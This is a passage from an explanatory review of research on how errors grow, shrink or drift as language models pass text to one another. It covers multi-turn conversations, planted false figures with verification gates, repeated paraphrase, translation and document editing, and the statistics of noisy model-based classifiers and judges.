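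Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instruction explained little of this drop, since models that got all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance. The models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on these early answers when the missing facts arrived.

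One comparison nearly isolates the effect of the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 90.9 on four of the tasks when it received all the pieces as a list, but 76.6 when it received them again together at the end of a conversation that contained its own failed attempts.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others, which seems at odds with the cure Sinha and colleagues found. In the adding task, a model has everything it needs at every turn, while in these conversations it starts with some information missing. Reasoning may make this problem worse, because the reasoning models wrote replies that were 33% longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. By the last turn, though, the models had all the facts and could have started again. The cure therefore seems to require a model to go back to the original information, which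 it may not do even when that information is in its context.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They blame a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, not a lack of capability, and report that a method aimed at this gap greatly reduces the loss. Both accounts can be true if the model first misreads the user and its reliance on that misreading then makes later replies worse. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites evidence for the second step: removing all of a model's own earlier replies sometimes doesn't make a conversation worse. It also cites work showing that models can often correct an error once they know where it is, but struggle to find it on their own.

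### False premises from outside

Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models could ignore their earlier totals because they still had the numbers needed to recompute them. A model that receives a finished claim from another model, without the source, cannot recompute it. It can only compare the claim with what it learned in training, which is little use for checking a figure such as a ferry company's passenger numbers for last year.

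A false premise can lead a model to answer incorrectly even when its weights contain the right answer. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) cites earlier findings that injected false premises cut accuracy by 10% to 72% on questions where the model had the correct knowledge. Training models to reason did not eliminate the problem, and explicit instructions to correct the premise worked less than half the time.

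Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested the effect of reasoning. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations that support the claim. With reasoning turned on or up, the models still failed to reject 26% to 42% of the false claims. For the most insistent requests, the failure rate was 37% to 70%. The added reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on false claims only from 68.6% to 73.7%.

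The researchers then read 240 replies in which two of the models endorsed a false claim. The reasoning expressed doubt in 57% of them. In most of those cases, the model made small errors while gathering supporting evidence, and later steps built on these errors until they reached a conclusion that was confident and coherent but wrong. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models backtrack less on facts than in math or logic because a false fact gives fewer signs that something has gone wrong.

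The test is only indirect evidence about models that read other models' output, because the premises were presented as coming from users. Some users explicitly requested an article supporting the premise, so the model may have agreed partly because it was asked to. A figure passed along by another program comes with no such request.

Reasoning can also lock in a model's own mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) tracked models' wrong beliefs about how to solve interactive visual puzzles. In 68% of attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, and the model switched to the correct one in only 6.5%. Models invented observations in 58% of the attempts with the shortest reasoning and 85% of those with the longest. When a model did switch, it was almost always because the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

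## What happens to a false claim when one model passes it to the next

A handoff can make a false claim harder to check. Anyone with the Tarn Ferries annual report can look up the figure of 4.7 million passengers and see that it is wrong. Checking growth of 17.5% takes two look-ups and a division, and the report has no entry to compare with "a strong year driven by returning tourists". Singh and Pawar call this progression the hallucination snowball, and measured it by planting false figures in their financial pipeline. But in *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed errors through another kind of chain and found that they decline.

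### Planting false figures

Singh and Pawar took their questions from FinanceBench, a set of 150 expert-annotated questions and answers about company filings, and kept the 140 that produced numbers they could alter. All four stages ran on GPT-4o-mini. After the Researcher extracted the figures for a question, a program changed two or three of them, which gave 346 false figures in total. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The Analyst, Writer and Reviewer then worked from the altered text.

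Two detectors checked the output of each stage for the false figures. One was GPT-4o, prompted to act as a forensic auditor but given no source documents, so it could only judge whether a claim looked suspicious. The other was a program that compared numbers, with a 1% tolerance, against the reference answers, the evidence from the filings and the Researcher's unaltered text.

| Output of | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the matching program | Detected by either |
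|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o lost 11.6 points at the first handoff and 7.2 at the second, but only 2.3 at the third, because the Reviewer changed little. In the final reports, neither instrument detected 82 of the 346 figures (23.7%). Singh and Pawar argue that the pipeline made these errors undetectable, since every one was detectable at the start. Their table puts the share detectable at the start slightly lower, at 97.7%.

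A stronger model in the auditor's role catches more false figures but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave the same job to four other models, using the Researcher's output, where the false figures are still plain numbers. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The four models caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a cost that is 20% too high still looks reasonable for a large company. The study reports no false-alarm rate for any of these auditors, so it is hard to know how useful they would be, since a model that flagged every number would also catch every false one.

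Detection rates may also have fallen because the Writer left some false figures out, since no instrument can detect a figure that is no longer in the text. The first experiment didn't track how many of the 346 were still in the text, but a later one, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash at every stage, did track this for its own false figures. Without any checks, 92.2% of them were present after the Analyst, 65.9% after the Writer and 60.7% at the end.

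If figures vanished at the same rate in the first experiment, GPT-4o would have flagged about 74% of the false figures present at the start and 84% of those present at the end. The comparison is rough, because different models wrote the texts and GPT-4o may have received credit for flagging a ratio computed from a figure that was no longer there. But some of the 23.7% that Singh and Pawar count as undetected survivors had probably dropped out of the report.

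A report can still be wrong after the planted number drops out. Singh and Pawar appear to have checked for the falsehood by searching for a figure within 2% of that number. If a writing stage omits "4.7 million" but keeps the false "growth of 17.5%", this search misses the error. The 60.7% may therefore understate how often the falsehood survived in some form.

### Where to put the checks

Singh and Pawar ran the Gemini pipeline in three versions: with no checks, with one check after the last stage, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. Each check, which they call a gate, was a program that compared numbers with known reference values. A gate at a handoff marked the figures that contradicted those values and passed its corrections to the next stage.

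| | No checks | One check at the end | A check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all. But the check at the end could only detect errors, not correct a figure or send the report back. It had no way to change the survival rate, so the gap between 60.7% and 58.4% must be chance variation between runs. The early checks could correct errors, so the experiment varied both the timing of the checks and their ability to make corrections. In a fairer test, the final check could replace the figure, hold back the report or rerun the pipeline. Early checks should still have some advantage, because changing 4.7 million to 4.1 million in a finished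 report leaves the 17.5% and the returning tourists in place. The experiment doesn't show how large that advantage is.

The quality scores measure internal consistency, and the evaluator didn't have the filings. The scores vary by chance too. The first two versions of the pipeline produced their reports in the same way, yet their scores differ by 0.28. Singh and Pawar estimate that the gates lowered the score by 0.51 points, using the version with one final check as the baseline. The drop is only 0.23 relative to the version with no checks, which is smaller than the 0.28 difference that arose by chance.

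Some loss of quality is still plausible. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught a false figure, the later stages removed it without putting in the correct one, so the text lost that detail.

Singh and Pawar also build a mathematical model from the gate results. The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. They treat these rates as the probabilities that an error escapes as it turns from a raw figure into a ratio, then a narrative, then an approved conclusion, and multiply them to predict a survival rate of 10.6%. However, the rates measure how well the checker works, not what the transformations do to an error. A pipeline without gates catches no errors, so the formula predicts 100% survival, but the measured rate was 60.7%.

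The escape rates also count figures that were no longer in the text for a gate to catch. The last column below corrects for this, assuming that every figure a gate caught was still in the text.

| Gate after | False figures still in the text | Caught, as a share of all 346 | Caught, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
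| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 44% |

On this count, the gates did almost as well on the Analyst's output as on the raw figures. The Writer's narrative made figures harder to match, but the third gate missed 56% of those it could have caught, not 89.3%. Some of the figures it missed may have been hard to match from the start.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that the gates miss errors independently. If they did, they would together catch about 89% of the false figures, but they caught 76.9%. The first gate missed 85, and the other two caught five of those, when independent gates would have caught about 48. All three compared numbers with the same kind of reference values by the same rule, so when one gate missed a figure, the others tended to miss it too. Singh and Pawar compare the predicted miss rate of 10.6% with the 16.2% of figures that survived, and attribute the gap to reformatted numbers,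 but they should have compared it with the 23.1% that no gate caught.

They advise investing in the first gate before the others, since it made nearly all of the new detections. But they didn't test a pipeline with only that gate, and the later gates may have helped by repeating its warnings. At least 45% of all the false figures were still in the Analyst's text after the first gate had flagged them.

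The experiment's design also favours an early check, because every planted error was already in the text when it reached the first gate. A gate there can't catch the returning tourists, which the writing stage invents later. The gates also had reference values prepared in advance, while a bank's gate would have to find the right number in the filing, the same task the extraction stage got wrong. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they didn't test errors of less than 5%, which would be harder to catch. Both pipelines also ran on small models that are now old.

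They also don't test an alternative that might reduce the need for gates. Each stage could pass its figures in labelled fields, each with a citation, instead of in free text. A later stage or a final check could then trace the 4.7 million figure back to a page of the annual report, if the designer gave it access.

### A chain in which errors decline

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 cascades, in which one model answered a prompt and each later model wrote an updated answer. Half the cascades used two models and half used three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. In the three-model cascades, the average hallucination score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-model cascades, the hallucination score fell less, from 0.413 to 0.345, and accuracy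 hardly changed.

An answer can get a lower hallucination score while becoming less accurate. The scoring method splits an answer into claims and rates each one by its similarity to a list of reference facts and by a model's judgment of whether it is supported. The score is the average over all the claims, so 0.422 doesn't mean that 42% of them were false. Deleting a doubtful claim or replacing a precise claim with a vaguer, safer one lowers the average, but either change can also remove correct detail.

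Jamshidi and colleagues also matched the claims in each answer to those in the next. They classified 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as hallucinations that persisted and 7.3% as hallucinations that got worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were true claims that the next model distorted or dropped. In the repair recursion, these figures would put the repair probability at about 35%, or 47% if deleted claims count as repaired. Even the best rates in *Detection Without Correction* implied a repair probability of only about 10%.

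The falling scores could reflect a change of model rather than repeated revision, because GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The published averages show this order. For example, Llama's average over the whole benchmark matches the score for the third position to six decimal places.

A comparison of all six possible orders helps to separate the effect of a model's position from differences between the models. The final score was lowest, at 0.263, in a chain that ended with Llama, and highest, at 0.338, in one that ended with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it answered first, but 0.326 or 0.338 when it answered last. That is a fall of 0.08 to 0.09 for the same model, or somewhat more than half of the headline figure.

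Other results also suggest caution about the size of the effect. When Jamshidi and colleagues removed parts of their scoring method, such as splitting answers into claims, the final score rose from 0.272 to as much as 0.338, even though those parts weren't used to write the answers. The topic mattered more than the length of the chain, with average scores of 0.265 for photosynthesis and 0.487 for black holes. The three-model chain was the least accurate of the four methods in their final comparison. Having the model answer from retrieved documents gave an accuracy of 0.815 and a hallucination score of 0.352.

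### How far the measures explain the disagreement

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The number of planted figures also fell at every stage of Singh and Pawar's pipeline, even without checks. Singh and Pawar claim that the remaining errors become harder to detect, which can be true even if there are fewer of them.

Neither study measures whether one error turns into several. Singh and Pawar track the planted figures but don't count the false ratios and explanations that later stages build on them. The score that Jamshidi and colleagues use can fall even as the number of false claims rises, as long as enough true claims are added too. If an answer with one false claim and one true claim gains two more false ones and four more true ones, the false share drops from 50% to 38%.

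The instruments also detect different errors. A sentence that gives 4.7 million passengers is almost identical to one that gives 4.1 million, so a similarity measure may rate one as well supported by the other. The judging model is likely to detect the difference. A numerical gate detects it immediately, but can't assess a false statement about why the Roman Empire fell.

But the choice of measure can't explain everything, because the chains also differ. Every model in Jamshidi and colleagues' cascades received the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The topics were also covered in training, so a later model could check a claim about chloroplasts against what it had learned. The Analyst in the financial pipeline received only the previous stage's text and was unlikely to have learned a particular company's costs in training. It also had to turn the figures into something new, whereas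 the models in the cascades kept revising the same answer, so its claims stayed in a form that the next model could check.

Singh and Pawar also planted their errors, whereas the models in the main cascades made their own. Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs with planted errors, which would have allowed a closer comparison, but their results tables don't report those runs separately. Until someone varies these conditions one at a time, the evidence fits the idea that later models repair errors when they know the subject or have the source, and otherwise mostly pass them on or drop them. Tarn Ferries' passenger numbers are an example of the second case.

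### The 17-fold figure

Multi-agent systems without coordination are widely said to amplify errors 17-fold, which seems to strongly support the idea that errors grow as one model passes them to the next. The figure comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT. They compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, across 260 combinations of model, task and design. They report an error amplification factor of 17.2 for "independent" agents and 4.4 for agents whose work passes through a central orchestrator.

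Kim and colleagues define the factor as a measure of the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents, not as a count of wrong answers. They estimate it from the tokens in records of each run. Their separate ratio for failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded at 46.6% of tasks and independent agents at 37.0%, so the failure rate rose from 53.4% to 63.0%, a factor of 1.18. The failure rate couldn't have risen 17-fold, because failing every task would have raised it by a factor of only 1.87.

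The paper's independent agents work in parallel and never read one another's output, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. No claim passes from one model to the next, so the result isn't evidence about chains of models. The paper's description of individual mistakes that "cascade to the final output" makes the misreading more likely.

The factor is puzzling even by its own definition. Kim and colleagues record a coordination failure rate of 0% for independent agents because these agents have no coordination to fail. When they controlled for their other measurements, the factor had no significant effect on performance (p = 0.658). They suggest that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between designs better than error propagation does.

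*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the number a different meaning. It defines amplification as the probability that the whole system fails divided by the probability that one agent does, and cites 17.2 and 4.4 in support of its analysis. It assumes that agents make errors independently and that a single uncaught error spoils the result. Under those assumptions, the three agents in Kim and colleagues' standard independent system could at most triple the failure rate of a single agent.

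Kim and colleagues' figures for factual errors are more relevant to where to place checks. On average, designs in which an orchestrator or the other agents checked each agent's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest on financial tasks, at 31.4%. Kim and colleagues say that structured numerical outputs made verification easier on these tasks. Their agents chose their own actions and used tools, so the effect may differ in size in a fixed pipeline.

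## How repeated rewriting changes a text

A chain of models can change a claim even when nobody deliberately adds an error and each model only has to translate, paraphrase or edit what it receives. Each pass can drop details that later models can't recover. Each model also tends to produce the wordings to which it assigns the highest probability, so repeated passes through the same model make a text more like that model's typical output.

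We can write the process as

$$T_{n+1} = P(T_n)$$

where T<sub>n</sub> is the text after n passes and P is one pass through the model with a given instruction. If P returns a text unchanged, that text is a fixed point. If two texts turn into each other, they form a limit cycle. A fixed point or cycle that draws in other texts is called an attractor. A text that starts far from one may change a lot in the first few passes and then hardly at all. Nothing in the equation favours truth, so a false sentence can be as stable as a true one.

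Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, and found that the texts tended to end up alternating between two versions. One sentence concerned the filibuster, a procedure that lets a minority in the US Senate block a vote. The human writer called it a "balance" that stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By GPT-4o-mini's seventh paraphrase, this had become a "safeguard" that stops them from "dominating the minority". The eighth made it a "protection" against "overpowering the minority", and the ninth matched the seventh except for one added word. The meaning barely changed, but the chain lost variety by repeating two versions when many were possible.

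The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated between four models or four paraphrasing prompts, and they also appeared in translation and polishing. However, at each pass the program generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, which itself pushes the text towards the forms the model is most likely to produce. The text may vary more in a chain that generates one output at each pass and uses it without selection.

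### A hundred translations

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts survive repeated translation. The researchers had small models translate each of 450 short passages from English into another language and back 100 times. The passages came from book summaries, film scripts and news. The table paraphrases one news sentence as Llama-3.1-8B translated it through Thai.

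| Pass | What the English version reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | A fine for a lorry driver whose slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | A fine for a lorry driver whose stone slab fell off on a bend and damaged a passing car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A $50,000 fine for a bus that lost a large rock on a bend and forced passing cars off the road |
| 50 | $50,000 in compensation for a bus that a large rock hit as it changed lanes in a city, causing an explosion |
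| 100 | $50,000 in compensation for a small car that a large rock hit, causing an explosion |

The first two rewriting passes make some details vaguer. By pass 10, the value of the car has become the amount of the fine, and by pass 50 the culprit has become the victim. The last 50 passes change the text less than the first ten. The number 50,000 appears in every version, so a checker that only looked for matching numbers might accept them all.

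Mohamed and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, in which a model checks a text claim by claim against the original. Chains through French, German and Dutch lost facts most slowly, and chains through Thai usually lost them fastest. The researchers point to similarity with English, including a shared script, and to how much of each language was in the models' training data. Script alone can't explain the differences, because chains through Vietnamese lost facts slightly faster than chains through Chinese with Mistral-7B, even though Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet.

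The reported rate of loss is an average gradient, which for news was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai with Llama. These numbers are useful for ranking the chains, but they can't be average losses per pass, because a score between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 0.01 per pass on average over 100 passes.

Longer chains did worse. When each pass went through both French and Thai, with Llama and Mistral assigned at random, the factuality score fell to 0.063 by pass 10 and 0.04 by pass 100. With Chinese and German added, it fell to 0.054 by pass 10 and again reached 0.04 by pass 100. The scores leveled off because they were already close to zero, so a stable score doesn't mean that a chain has settled on an acceptable version. Adding languages also raised the number of translations per pass from three to five, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the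 effect of more translations.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. Llama and Mistral together did slightly worse than either alone when translating through French. When translating through Thai, they did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. Adding a third model, Gemma, to the chain that used both languages slowed the loss. The quality of the models in a chain seems to matter more than their number.

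Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less probable word, limited the damage. At temperatures close to zero, Llama's translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two passes and then stayed level. This is expected near a fixed point, because once a model that nearly always picks the most probable word has reproduced a text exactly, it will keep doing so. At higher temperatures, a random choice can move the text away from that point.

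After 100 passes, the content of one news item differed with the temperature. With the temperature near zero, the item still reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish associations over the booing of national anthems before a match. At 0.75, it falsely reported that the anthems themselves had given offence. At 1.0, it reported only that UEFA had sanctioned the associations over unspecified "incidents", which is true but less detailed.

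Llama also preserved more of the original when the prompt told it not to add, omit or modify any details than when the prompt only asked for a translation. The losses in the main experiments occurred even though the prompt asked for all of the original meaning.

Mohamed and colleagues also ran paraphrasing chains, and factual accuracy was still falling at pass 100. This can be consistent with the two-step cycles, because wording can nearly repeat while small changes accumulate, such as "simple" in the filibuster sentence. All the models in these experiments had only seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may preserve much more.

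### How much freedom the instruction leaves

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) compared three tasks that leave a model different amounts of freedom: rephrasing a text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, and continuing it. For each of six models and each task, the researchers ran five chains of 50 passes from each of 20 starting texts. They tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not whether the texts were true.

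To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its starting value:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0$$

If the same relation held for every further 50 passes and s were between −1 and 1, the value would approach I/(1 − s), which they call the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 400 characters and s is 0.2, which gives a strength of 0.8. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 600 after 50 passes and 520 after 100, approaching 500. At a strength of 1, every text would be the same length after 50 passes, whatever its starting length.

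Continuing a text gave the strongest attractors, followed by taking inspiration from it and then rephrasing it. The tasks themselves partly explain this, since writing something new calls for keeping less of the old text's tone and length than rephrasing does. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. The direction of change could depend on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

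Comparing models after only one pass can lead to choosing the wrong one for a chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine passes Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but their formula produces one whenever the influence of a chain's starting value weakens. The formula also gives each attractor only one position, while the positivity of the Llama models' texts ended up in two clusters. The evidence that less restrictive instructions produce more drift is stronger, because an additional experiment that changed only how much the models could vary the text gave the same result.

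*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulations that use language models to study human societies, raises a related objection that messages may stay accurate along a chain because the instructions ask for accuracy. Liu and colleagues (2025) had run a telephone game with 15 agents, telling each to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The audit reran the game with that instruction, without it, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. Without the accuracy instruction, the messages drifted from the original meaning significantly faster (p < 0.0001).

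The audit also found no significant difference between the chain with no instruction and the one told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079), but this is only weak evidence that the two behave alike. The reported coefficient for this comparison was 0.044, four times the 0.011 for removing the accuracy instruction, so there may be a real difference that this much data can't establish.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticises Perez and colleagues' design because its agents paraphrase without memory, whereas people absorb a story and later reconstruct it. This matters for conclusions about human rumours, but less for fixed pipelines, which usually have no such memory either and whose designers can keep the accuracy instruction in every prompt. Still, the objection shows that how faithfully a chain preserves a text depends on more than the model.

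### Editing the same document again and again

Many people ask a model to revise the same document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using 19 models and 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, Python code and sheet music. Each edit in their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, comes with an instruction that reverses it. For instance, the model splits a ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back in date order in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original. After each pair of edits, a program scores how similar the document is to the original, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

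| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost 25 points on average, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting 25% of the content. But the score weights errors by importance, so it doesn't measure the share of the text that changed. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 alters one number but can lower a recipe's score by many points. Results also varied widely by type of document. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 domains.

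Most of the damage came in sudden drops, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Losses of at least ten points in one pair of edits made up 81% of GPT 5.4's total decline, and 55% of its runs had at least one such loss within 20 edits. A user who finds the first few edits flawless therefore can't assume that the later ones will be.

The kind of damage also differed between models. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in the two Claude models. The rest of the loss came from content that was present but wrong. If we apply these shares to the scores after 20 edits, wrong content accounts for about 25 points of GPT 4o's loss and about 20 points of Claude 4.6 Opus's. This is a rough estimate because the breakdown covers only 38 domains and GPT 4o had deleted much of what it could have corrupted. Still, most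 of Claude 4.6 Opus's advantage over GPT 4o seems to come from deleting less. Laban and colleagues note that deletions may be easier to notice because the document shrinks.

Another, smaller test compared repeating one edit and its reverse with cycling through several different edits. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 when it repeated the same pair and 66.9 when the edits varied. Repeating an edit lets the document settle close to a stable form, while a different edit can introduce new errors. Alternating prompts hadn't broken the paraphrasing cycles, but those prompts all asked for the same operation.

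With varied edits, the decline slowed but didn't stop. In a run of 100 edits, GPT 5.4 lost 27 points over the first 20 and another 14 over the next 80. In a separate test, it scored 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. It scored 71.5 in the main experiment, 77.8 with irrelevant files removed from the context, and 68.3 with basic tools for handling files and running code.

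The benchmark's score may overstate how well models edit, because an edit that is only partly carried out may be easier to reverse. A model acting as judge found that about one step in six was incomplete in this way. Because every edit has to be reversible, the benchmark also excludes ordinary summarising, which discards detail on purpose.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says that deployed systems can limit the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but it gives no measurements of how much these help. Newer models may also do better, since the GPT models' score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between versions released 16 months apart. Some verification checks would be simple. For example, after a model splits a ledger, a program with the original can confirm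 that every entry appears exactly once and that the total is unchanged.

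## Wrong labels and checks that share the same errors

A program can confirm that a split ledger still adds up, but it can't easily check whether a post is abusive or an essay answers the question, so designers often give those jobs to another model. The model may be a filter that selects which pages to keep, a judge that marks answers right or wrong, or a labeller that sorts documents into categories. All three are classifiers, so the same arithmetic applies to their mistakes.

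Suppose a filter checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful posts (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The filter is right about 95% of the posts, but only 27% of the posts it flags are harmful. Harmless posts are so much more common that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of harmful posts it catches. A later stage that receives only the label "harmful" has no information about this error rate. If it counts the labels for a monthly report, it will put the share of harmful posts at 6.7%, more than three times the true figure. If it suspends users for flagged posts, nearly three in four suspensions will be mistakes.

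### Recovering the true rate

Anyone who knows the filter's sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let θ be the true share of harmful posts, q<sub>1</sub> the sensitivity and q<sub>0</sub> the specificity. The share of posts that the filter flags is then

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

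The first term covers harmful posts and the second covers false alarms. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, this is 0.017 divided by 0.85, or 2%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models that grade other models' answers. The judge in their example accepts 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. A model that got every question wrong would still score 30%. This judge overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that.

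The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates, which come from a calibration sample that both people and the judge labelled. If someone measured the filter's specificity as 94% instead of 95%, the corrected share of harmful posts would fall from 2% to 0.8%. At 96%, it would rise to 3.1%. People would have to label about 1,800 harmless posts to measure the specificity to within one percentage point.

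Poor judges make the problem worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², where J is the denominator in the formula for θ. All else equal, the variance would be about 18 times as large for a judge with a J of 0.2 as for the filter, whose J is 0.85. The corrected figure can then be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

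Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. The 490 harmless posts are still labeled "harmful" in any later stage that reads posts individually.

### How wrong labels mislead a later analysis

Suppose a researcher uses the filter to compare two forums, and 2% of posts are harmful in the first and 4% in the second. The filter flags 6.7% of posts in the first and 8.4% in the second, so the second forum's share of harmful posts seems to be only a quarter higher when it is actually twice as high.

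Errors that differ between the forums can do more damage. Suppose 2% of posts are harmful in both, but many members of the second forum write in a dialect that the filter often mistakes for abuse, so its specificity there is only 90%. It flags 11.6% of the second forum's posts and 6.7% of the first's, and the researcher finds a difference that doesn't exist. Labelling a million more posts would only make the false difference more statistically significant. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) likewise distinguishes small, roughly random errors, which mostly shrink the estimated effects, from large, systematic ones, which produce estimates that don't converge on the truth as the data grow.

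In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels produced by language models lead social scientists to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with the models' labels, and treated the result from the human labels as correct.

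| Source of labels | Found an effect where there was none | Missed a real effect | Reversed a real effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, so 31% isn't the share of published findings that are wrong. The smallest models, at 50%, do little better than random labels, at 52.6%. In their list of recommendations, Baumann and colleagues give lower figures of 27% for the largest models and 47% for the smallest.

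Some of these disagreements arise because the result is close to the significance threshold. When the human labels give a p-value just above 0.05, changing a few labels can push it below, and the false positive rate in these cases approaches 70%. But error rates also stayed high far from the threshold, and accurate labelling offered limited protection. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The example of the two forums shows how this can happen. The filter is right about at least 90% of the posts in each forum, but its mistakes fall mostly on one side of the comparison.

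Baumann and colleagues call these errors "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. The errors can happen without bad intent, but a researcher who wanted to cheat could easily have done so. By choosing among the tested models and prompts, they could have obtained a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Increasing model size alone gave diminishing returns, and moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion one reduced the risk by only five points. The newest models in the study, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, came out in spring 2025, so current ones may do better.

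### Training a second model on the labels

If a developer trained a new classifier on the filter's output, 73% of the examples labeled "harmful" would be harmless. Random mistakes tend to average out in training because they share no pattern for the new model to learn, but the dialect posts do, so the model may learn to treat the dialect itself as harmful.

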